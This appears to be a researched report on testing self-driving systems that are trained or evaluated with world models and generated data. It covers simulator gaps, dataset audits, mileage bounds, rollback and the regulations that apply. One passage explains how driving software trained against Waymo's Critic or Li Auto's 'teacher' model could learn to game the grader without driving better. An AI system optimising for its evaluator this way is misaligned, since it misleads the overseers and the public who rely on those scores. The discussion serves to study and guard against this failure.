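A simulator can hide failures that would happen on the road, or produce failures that wouldn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms. False confidence can put a faulty car on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports a small example of false alarms. A driving system failed all three runs in a standard simulator, although the real vehicle had completed the same scenario in all three attempts. When the researchers rendered the images from a reconstruction of the real scene, the system completed all three simulated runs.

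Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only the images can't show whether errors in them change how the car drives.

The simulated vehicle can also be wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated stunts with the same stunts in a real vehicle. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real roll. Speed may explain part of the excess acceleration. The simulated vehicle reached 12.8 m/s and the real one 5.6 m/s, which would account for a factor of about five, because sideways acceleration on a given curve grows with the square of speed. But higher speed would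 not explain the low roll, since stronger sideways acceleration should make a vehicle lean more. The researchers noticed the defect only when they compared the two sets of measurements.

All these comparisons need a real counterpart. For crashes, evaluators can use recorded accidents, as the Wisconsin researchers did. For a tornado on a motorway, they may have no recording, in which case they can only check the physics and ask people whether the scene looks plausible.

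They also need to test the version that developers use. Xiaomi's engineers trained their world model in three stages. The first two included about 78,000 clips meant to teach cause and effect, some of which showed vehicle collisions, but the last used only driving and robot recordings. The last stage makes the model fast enough for closed-loop use, but *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* warns that its methods can sharply reduce the variety of the model's output. The engineers chose a balanced set of recordings to counteract this. However, they ran their main tests of video quality, scene perception and camera control before the last stage. A model could pass a test of how well it simulates collisions before that stage and lose the ability during it.

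### The dataset

Every clip in a training set needs a record of whether it came from sensors or a generator, which real drive it started from, which version of the generator produced it, and what labelled it. An auditor can test these records by picking clips at random and tracing each one back to its source. The audit should fail if a generated clip is tagged as a real recording, or if a variant of a drive from the test set appears in the training set.

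The second fault is easy to introduce by accident. A developer might set aside a drive to test the detector when another team has already used it to train the generator. The detector then learns from the output of a model trained on the test data. The simplest protection is to test on real drives recorded after all training has finished. This works even for generators built on general video models, whose original training videos the developer may be unable to list. DriveDreamer-RSI used test results to choose what to generate next, which engineers must also avoid.

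Records of origin don't show whether a label is correct, so people must search the raw recordings for road users that the labelling model missed. Random sampling is inefficient for rare classes. If one frame in 10,000 contains a wheelchair user, a random sample of 3,000 frames has only about a 26% chance of including one. Searching where wheelchair users are likely to be, such as near hospitals, works better, as does using a second model with different training data to suggest frames. An audit still can't find events that the fleet never recorded.

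### The trained system

To find out whether generated data helped, the developer trains one system with it and another without it, using the same real data and the same number of steps. Equal training matters because longer training alone can produce most or all of the gain, as the perception experiments showed. The developer then tests both systems on the same held-out real data and reports a separate result for each class.

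Rare classes need more test examples than most datasets contain. If a detector misses a share q of wheelchair users, its chance of finding all n of them in a test is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound for q:

q ≈ 3/n

A detector that finds all 30 wheelchair users in a test could still miss about 10% of wheelchair users in general. It would have to find all of about 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1%. These must be different people in different places, because 300 frames of one person are closer to a single observation than to 300.

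A measured difference between two detectors can also be due to chance. Suppose a test contains 100 wheelchair users. The detector trained with generated data finds eight people the other misses, but misses three the other finds. Its recall is five percentage points higher, yet two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time.

A policy also has to drive in a closed-loop test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two common open-loop scores had almost no correlation with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports poor agreement and suggests that policies may do worst in the rare moments when they are uncertain. Giving those moments more weight raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. Such a test can help developers decide which policies to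 examine further, but matching simulator results doesn't show that it predicts how a policy will drive on real roads.

The closed-loop test should run in a simulator that wasn't used to train the policy and preferably wasn't trained on the same recordings.

Finally, engineers must repeat the perception tests on the car's own hardware. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a released model scored 0.481 mAP on vehicles when its memory updated every half second, but 0.420 when the memory updated with every camera frame. The network was the same both times, so testing the network alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

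### How far a car must drive without a failure

The same rule applies to distance. If dangerous events occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so after n kilometres without an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about one event per n/3 kilometres.

Baidu, which runs the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go, says it releases a version of its world model to passengers only after road testing with a safety operator and without a dangerous event. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) quotes Yang Ze, the head of Baidu's world model team, as saying that this testing averages more than 700,000 km per version. Covering that distance without a dangerous event puts an upper limit on the rate of about one event per 233,000 km.

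The bound depends on what Baidu counts as dangerous, which Gasgoo doesn't specify. If an operator brakes early, nothing dangerous may happen, even though the software would have hit someone. Baidu would need to count such interventions and work out what the car would have done without them. The test driving must also cover the conditions the service will operate in, because a fault that appears only in snow won't show up in 700,000 km of dry weather.

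Repeated attempts weaken the bound too. A version that causes one dangerous event per 233,000 km has a 5% chance of passing, but if Baidu tested ten such versions, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Evaluators therefore need to know how many versions failed.

Deaths are far rarer than dangerous events. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Urtasun gives rounder rates for human drivers: one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and one fatality per 100 million. At those rates, the distances are:

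| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Distance without such an event |
|---|---|
| At most one dangerous event per 233,000 km | 700,000 km |
| No more life-threatening accidents than human drivers | 48 million km |
| No more fatal crashes than human drivers | 483 million km |

The last distance is about 690 times as long as Baidu's test and twice the 240 million km that Apollo Go's whole fleet has driven without a safety operator, over many versions of the software. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 760 million km, even if the crash was bad luck.

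The operator of a large fleet can measure safety by counting injuries, which are more common than deaths. Waymo told Axios that over 127 million miles, its cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it is based on real outcomes. It covers only the versions that drove those miles, and a version trained on new generated data could behave differently.

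### How simulation can reduce road testing

Simulated kilometres can't simply replace real ones in these calculations, because the result would then describe the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, propose a sounder method. Engineers reconstruct a set of real drives in a simulator, so that each has a real result and a simulated one. They then run many more simulated drives and calculate

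estimate = real average + β × (average of the extra simulated drives − simulated average of the paired drives)

The simulator is used here mainly to show whether the paired drives were unusually easy or hard. Suppose the cars kept an average of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle in the real drives and 9 metres in the simulated copies. If the average over thousands of other simulated drives is 8 metres, the paired drives were probably easier than normal. With β = 0.9, the estimate for real driving becomes 10 − 0.9 × (9 − 8) = 9.1 metres. If the simulated distances are always one metre too low, the estimate doesn't change, because the error is the same in both simulated averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

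The variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results. With n paired drives and k extra simulated ones, the best choice of β reduces the variance to this share of its original value:

1 − r² × k/(k + n)

With unlimited simulation, the developer needs only 1 − r² times as many real drives for the same precision. At r = 0.9, that is 0.19, or about a fifth as many.

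Luo and colleagues, who are mostly at NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Real and simulated measurements of the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated drives to 138 pairs of real and simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives. Unlimited simulation could have reduced the variance by about 99%.

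Simulation saved far fewer real tests when simulated and real results agreed poorly. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real tracking errors was only 0.07, and the variance barely changed. Training a network to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, which made 145 paired tests about as informative as 200 real ones.

A simulator's results can also correlate highly with real ones while its absolute success or crash rates are wrong. *DREAM* (2026) compared policies for robot arms in a reconstructed scene and on the real robot. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 for the two tasks, and the simulator ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated how often they succeeded. In a car, overestimating performance would be more dangerous. A simulator that showed half of every policy's real crash rate would still rank the policies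 perfectly. The similar ranking of Xiaomi's six policy versions in simulation and on the road is therefore better evidence for choosing between versions than for declaring one safe.

### When the simulator misses the crashes

Luo and colleagues measured ordinary driving and acknowledge that their method estimates average performance, not the risk of rare, extreme events. The simulator could predict the distance to the next car almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting crashes.

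To see why, score each drive as 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. A simulator in which no one ever crashes gives 0 every time. Its results don't vary with the real ones, so they provide no information and save no real driving. If it reproduces only some crashes, then for rare crashes

r² ≈ share of real crashes reproduced × share of simulated crashes that are real

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash. With unlimited simulation, the remaining variance would be:

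| Real crashes reproduced | False crashes in safe encounters | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 9% | None | 91% |
| 86% | None | 14% |
| 86% | 1% | 93% |

The shares of 9% and 86% match those of the worst and best world models in the Wisconsin accident tests. Even the best model would save almost nothing if its false-crash rate were 1%, because most of its simulated crashes would be false.

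Measuring this correlation also requires real crashes. If 138 paired drives all end safely, engineers can't tell whether the simulator would have reproduced a crash, and by the rule of three, the crash rate could still be about 2% per drive. They could add recorded accidents, but would then have to correct for selection bias. Simulation can still reveal particular failures that engineers can fix, which is probably its most useful role in testing for crashes.

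### How independent are the evaluators?

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data "to both build and validate world models is the ultimate in hubris". Developers often use the same tool for training and testing. KrASIA's *What exactly is a "world model" in smart driving?* describes how the Chinese carmaker Li Auto uses a world model as a "teacher" that scores its driving system. If the world model underestimates a danger, a driving system trained to score well may underestimate it too.

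Waymo's Critic is a separate model that flags poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also uses the Critic to select driving for correction in training. If the Critic fails to flag the car passing cyclists too closely, training may not correct the habit, and later Critic reports won't include it. A higher Critic score could then mean that the software has adapted to the Critic rather than that it drives better.

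Waymo could measure how often the Critic approves drives with serious faults by having people review a random sample of approved drives without knowing its verdict. If they found no serious faults in 3,000 drives, the true share would be at most about one in 1,000. That would still allow many faults in a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. Police reports and insurance claims would also help because they don't depend on the Critic noticing anything.

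Waymo's onboard validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer independent, but the layer also relies on AI. It can check for impossibly sharp turns with little information about the scene, but to rule out a collision it needs the positions of pedestrians. If those positions come from the same perception network that the planner uses, a pedestrian the network fails to detect will be missing from both the plan and the check. In its description of the layer, Waymo doesn't say where the positions come from.

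Engineers can test whether the safety layer works independently of the planner by deleting a pedestrian from the planner's list of objects and seeing whether the layer stops the car. They can also count how often the planner and the layer fail in the same scene. If this happens much more often than chance would predict, the two share a weakness.

Baidu introduced its world model, Apollo World, in November 2026. Gasgoo reports that Wang Liang, a senior architect at the company, describes it as an "examiner" of driverless safety. Baidu also already uses it to train Apollo Go's fleet, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. IT之家's *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相* adds that the test scenes come from real driving data and that the results feed back into the driving system. The world model therefore helps train the system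 it tests, and both depend on the company's own data.

Baidu proposes five criteria for such a model. The past must determine the future, and the simulated world must respond to actions. The model should also be physically accurate, remain stable over long periods and run in real time. Physical accuracy includes whether skills learned in the simulation still work in reality. This is the right thing to test, but the published account gives no pass mark or result.

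In Apollo World, AI agents control the other road users, so they can react when the robotaxi changes lanes. Evaluators have to check that these agents don't give way more readily than real drivers. Baidu could do this by comparing how often agents and people give way in a city whose recordings it didn't use to train Apollo World.

The road test is the most independent part of Baidu's process because it involves real pedestrians rather than ones generated by a model, but cost pushes the company to rely on it less. Apollo World can produce up to 100,000 km of driving a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of testing with one car. By that measure, 100 test cars would take about 11 weeks to cover 700,000 km, while Apollo World could do it in a week.

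Before shortening the road test, Baidu could use Apollo World to predict where each new version of its driving system will need an intervention, publish the predictions, and compare them with what happens on the road. Doing this for several versions would show how far Apollo World's results can replace real driving. Outside evaluators could do the same for other developers. EVMagz reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick have a project with UK government funding, DriveSafeSim, to study whether generative world models are suitable for formal safety evaluation.

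### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some faults will pass every earlier test, so the developer should give an update to a few cars first. Suppose an update causes one serious event per 100,000 km, and each car drives 300 km a day. A fleet of 5,000 cars would have 15 such events a day. If engineers needed two days to recognise the problem and restore the old software, about 30 more events would happen. If only 50 cars had the update, the first event would take about a week on average, but only 0.3 more events would be expected during the two-day delay.

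The size of this first group also determines how long the stage must last. Fifty cars cover 15,000 km a day, so they need 20 days without a serious event to put an upper bound of one per 100,000 km on the rate. They should drive in the same mix of places and weather as the full fleet. Gasgoo reports that each new city or larger service area requires a fresh round of validation. A first winter does too, for the same reason.

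Engineers can learn faster from more common events, such as hard braking. If the old version brakes hard five times on average over a given distance and the new one does so 12 times over the same distance, chance alone would produce a count that high only about 0.5% of the time. This is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because the new version may be braking for hazards that the old one missed.

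Automatic monitoring has a serious gap, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't record that it nearly hit her. To find such cases, the developer can save random stretches of raw sensor data and have people or a differently trained detector search them. Complaints from passengers and passers-by can also reveal near misses that are missing from the car's records.

Before the release, the developer should decide which events will stop it and make sure the previous version still works with the current maps and hardware. Rolling back won't help if the previous version has the same fault. In that case, the operator has to restrict where or when the cars drive, as Waymo did after a robotaxi entered a flooded lane.

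Restoring the old software also leaves the training data unchanged. If a batch of faulty generated clips caused the problem, the next version will learn from those clips again unless engineers find and remove them.

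## What do laws and standards require, and could investigators trace a crash to generated data?

The main rules for self-driving cars require developers to manage safety, test their systems and record crashes, but don't clearly require them to record which training data came from an AI model. No official investigation or recall in 2025 or 2026 appears to have named generated training data as a cause. This is weak evidence that such data has done no harm, because public findings usually explain what the software did, not which training examples led it to do so.

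The rules also differ in legal force. In early December 2026, they stood as follows:

| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Look for hazards that arise without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Manage the safety of AI, including its datasets |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Argue, with evidence, that the system is safe |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service |
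| EU type-approval rules | Binding | Approval before sale, including checks on simulation |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Binding on new vehicle types from July 2027 | Safety management, plus simulation, track and road tests |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary, with an update in preparation | None |

### Three voluntary standards

ISO 26262, an older standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. If a detector misses a wheelchair user because its training clips contained none, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, since nothing has broken. Developers who follow this standard reduce known hazards and search for unknown ones. Generated clips are better suited to reducing known hazards, since an engineer usually has to think of a scene before requesting it.

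ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as something engineers specify, check and maintain, much like software. For a batch of generated cyclist clips, engineers would state what the clips should teach the detector and check that the clips suit that purpose.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no pass mark for driving, so its value depends on how critically an assessor examines the evidence. If a developer claims that its detector finds wheelchair users, the assessor should reject test results based on labels from the same model that labelled the training data.

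Developers can ignore all three standards unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

### What the UN accepts as a credible simulation

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for an overlapping group of countries, including the United States and China, which incorporate its contents into their own law.

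Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, despite the June vote. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to member governments on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the governments object.

The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft global regulation combined simulation with track and road tests and required regular independent audits.

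UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria. As part of this, an amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce a simulated test) and identify its limitations. The amendment was in the text that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the June vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, officials may also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests, but the European Commission explained in April that these should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

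If a world model generated collisions in only 9% of scenes that really ended in one, as Vista did in the Wisconsin accident tests, these requirements would make the manufacturer list this as a limitation. An assessor could then refuse to accept the crash rate from the manufacturer's simulations. But the manufacturer would first have to discover the problem, and testing the world model only on ordinary drives wouldn't reveal it.

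The regulation also appears to set no minimum accuracy for simulations. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* suggests that this is because accuracy depends on how engineers configure a simulation, which makes toolchains hard to compare. rFpro sells simulation software and so has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable. A simulator accurate enough to test lane-keeping might be far too inaccurate to test emergency braking. Without a minimum, however, one authority may accept a simulation that another would reject, and countries that recognise the first authority's approval would then admit the car too.

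Negotiators discussed a related question at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones. GlobalAutoRegs lists the unresolved issues, which include levels of credibility, uncertainty and safety margins. Suppose a rule requires a car to stay at least one metre from a pedestrian, and the simulator's distances have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A simulated gap of exactly one metre would then be too small about half the time in reality. For 95% confidence, the simulated gap should be about

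1 + 1.645 × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 metres

This works only if the errors are random. If the simulated pedestrian always steps back in time, a larger margin won't reveal the danger.

The negotiators expect at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Training data and retraining

The credibility criteria apply to simulation that manufacturers use as evidence of safety. They might not apply to a generator used only to produce training clips, even if they would cover the same model when it is used for safety evidence.

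Officials have known about the gap in rules on training data since at least 2023, when a British expert suggested adding provisions on it to a draft UN resolution on AI in vehicles, as GlobalAutoRegs records. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to supplement the existing rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover the data's life cycle, model development, and later changes. It would regulate how a company works without requiring special AI tests or a new approval for each model update. This would be easier to apply to software that changes every few weeks, but an assessor could approve a well-run process that still produced a bad dataset.

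The rules for software changes are more developed. UN Regulation No. 156, which predates the new rules, requires manufacturers to document each update's purpose, the software versions involved and the systems it affects. A UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs similarly treats a retrained network as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update. The paper also assumes that safety systems don't keep learning on the road.

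Records like these would help investigators find the update in which a fault first appeared. But they might describe the change only as "improved detection of cyclists", without mentioning that the improvement came from 50,000 generated clips.

### How far EU law reaches

The EU has had its own type-approval rules for automated driving since 2022. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes amendments up to March 2026. The recitals call for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". They also call for manufacturers to report data from cars in use.

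The 2022 text lists five properties of a simulation to assess: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using it are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on the same subject. For a world model, assessing accuracy would require comparisons with real drives, and assessing the data and algorithms should lead an assessor to examine its training videos.

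Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled it, and look for gaps and biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. As passed in 2024, the article mentioned synthetic data only as a possible substitute for sensitive personal data, but its general duties would cover generated training clips too.

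But Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act exempts vehicles covered by type-approval law from most of its duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles. Carmakers will face duties like those in Article 10 only if the Commission includes them in vehicle law.

For the same reason, the Act's dates matter less to carmakers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that, after the 2026 amendments, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date makes Article 10 binding on a robotaxi. The first does matter for AI safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, which the Act lists. A city's traffic-control system could therefore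 face stricter rules on training data than the cars it directs.

### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, mostly acts once there are signs of a defect. It is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, advanced testing methods and data governance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so the final guidance probably won't be published soon.

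The UN's global regulation won't automatically change this. Before the June vote, NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft conflicted with US safety standards and how it might affect innovation. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to begin working some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

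China's GB 44721-2026 is a binding standard for cars and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, which can do all of the driving under set conditions. It excludes automated parking. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) notes that it replaces a version that was only recommended. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests during development.

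According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, an automated system in China must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human. Officials check the manufacturer's safety file and run confirmation tests. Separate mandatory standards cover software updates and the recording of driving data. The guide's author compiled it with the help of language models, so its claims need checking against the official texts.

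China may also address the training of driving models more directly. The guide lists six draft documents on AI in vehicles, published in November, including one on developing end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into driving commands in a single network. These would be guidance, not law. For now, the clearest difference between the two countries is that Chinese officials will examine a system before sale, while NHTSA mainly investigates after something has gone wrong. Neither country appears to require carmakers to disclose what share of their training data is generated.

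### A draft rule that names generated data

A draft rule for medicine manufacturing is more direct. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules, covering AI systems that help make medicines. The draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or test labels, and requires any company that does so to justify it fully. This addresses cases where a detector gets a perfect score because its test labels have the same gaps as its training labels.

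A ban on generated test data would suit driving less well than drug manufacturing, because a carmaker can't safely stage a child running into traffic the way a drug company can collect more photographs of damaged vials. A carmaker could still follow the principle behind such a ban by reporting results on real and generated tests separately and justifying each use of generated tests.

Rules for medical devices have another gap. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations covers models built on scientific principles, such as the physics of blood flow, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. A developer can defend a model of blood flow partly by explaining its equations. A video generator has no comparable equations for how a pedestrian moves, so its developer has to show that it is credible mainly by comparing its output with real recordings.

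### Has any investigation blamed generated data?

The public records of Waymo's school-bus recall disclose the dates of the faulty software and its replacement, the number of vehicles, the dangerous behaviour and an immediate cause. The software could treat the car as being in the bus's way.

That explanation doesn't reveal where the decision came from. An engineer may have written a rule that gave too much weight to clearing the road, without training data playing any part. A network could also have learned the behaviour from human drivers, earlier versions of Waymo's software or generated scenes. To tell which, investigators would need to know what changed in the August 2025 release that introduced the fault. Waymo's public explanation doesn't include this, and its accounts of the recalls over flooded roads, closed lanes and police hand signals also describe only behaviour. NHTSA can demand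 internal documents, so it may know more than it has published.

Investigators have traced a crash to a design decision. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators could find that omission in the software's design. If a trained network had a similar flaw, the cause might be that one kind of clip was missing from the millions used to train it.

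End-to-end systems make this even harder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told UN negotiators in October 2026 that it is hard to see how such systems make decisions, that their behaviour can be difficult to reproduce, and that this makes the root cause of an accident harder to find.

How much the lack of attributed crashes proves depends on how likely investigators are to recognise the cause. Suppose generated data contributes to a share f of software faults, and an investigation that encounters such a case names the data with probability d. The chance that n investigations never name it is

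(1 − f × d)^n

If generated data contributes to a fifth of faults and investigators recognise 5% of those cases, there is a 74% chance that they would not identify it in any of 30 investigations. If they recognised 90% of cases, the chance would be 0.3%. The true recognition rate is probably closer to 5%, since public findings rarely discuss training data. The lack of findings that implicate generated data is therefore compatible with either no harm or considerable harm.

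### The records an investigator would need

Suppose a robotaxi hits a wheelchair user, and investigators suspect a batch of generated clips. They would need these records:

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sensor recordings and the car's list of detected objects | Did the car miss the person, or detect them and react badly? |
| Software versions and the changes in each | When did the fault first appear? |
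| Origin of every training clip and label | Did that change add generated data, and from which real drives? |
| Generator version, settings, prompt and random seed | Can engineers recreate the clips and find others like them? |
| Comparison runs | Does the fault disappear without the clips? |
| Test results from before the release | Should the developer have caught the fault? |

The law covers the first record best. The June amendments to the UN's global regulation require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, the images would cover the last 97 metres before a collision. They could show a wheelchair user who is missing from the car's list of objects. But if the collision was too slight for the car to record an event, there may be no images.

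The remaining records connect the crash to the training data. If older versions of the software detect the wheelchair user in the recording and newer ones don't, investigators can look at the data the developer added between those versions. They might find generated street scenes in which wheelchair users appear without labels, which could have trained the network to treat them as background. This would be a plausible explanation but not proof, because the developer may have changed the network's design at the same time.

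Engineers can test the explanation by retraining the network with the suspect clips and again with the same number of other clips, keeping everything else the same. The replacements shouldn't contain labelled wheelchair users, because those could improve detection on their own. The engineers also need to repeat each run with different random starting values, because training twice on identical data can produce different networks. If nine of ten networks trained with the suspect clips miss the wheelchair user, and one of ten trained without them does, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 900 comparisons.

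Such a comparison can show that particular clips caused harm, but not that the generator failed to supply clips the network needed. If a generator left out the wheelchair users in its source recordings, removing its clips wouldn't add them to the training data. Investigators would instead have to compare the number of wheelchair users in the recordings with the number in the generator's output, which is possible only if the developer kept both.

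Generated data can also contribute to a crash without entering the training set, if it makes a faulty version of the driving software look safe in testing. To check this, investigators could start the developer's world model from the recorded scene a second before the collision. If it repeatedly predicts that the car passes safely, the simulated tests may have hidden the danger. Investigators would have to use the version of the world model that was used to test the software before release, since a later one may have been trained on data from the crash.

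Investigators also need the legal power to obtain these records. According to the Chinese guide, courts there have been able since September to order companies to produce complete driving data from a crash. Under a new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. The EU power could extend to training records, if they exist, whereas the Chinese one concerns data recorded by the car.

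A carmaker may not have the records needed to trace a crash to generated data if it bought the driving system from a supplier. Britain raised this problem in October, when UN negotiators considered whether to approve driving systems separately from the cars that contain them. GlobalAutoRegs lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the risks. If the supplier bought its training clips from another company, the carmaker that has to explain the crash may need to go through the supplier to get that company's record of how a model generated them.
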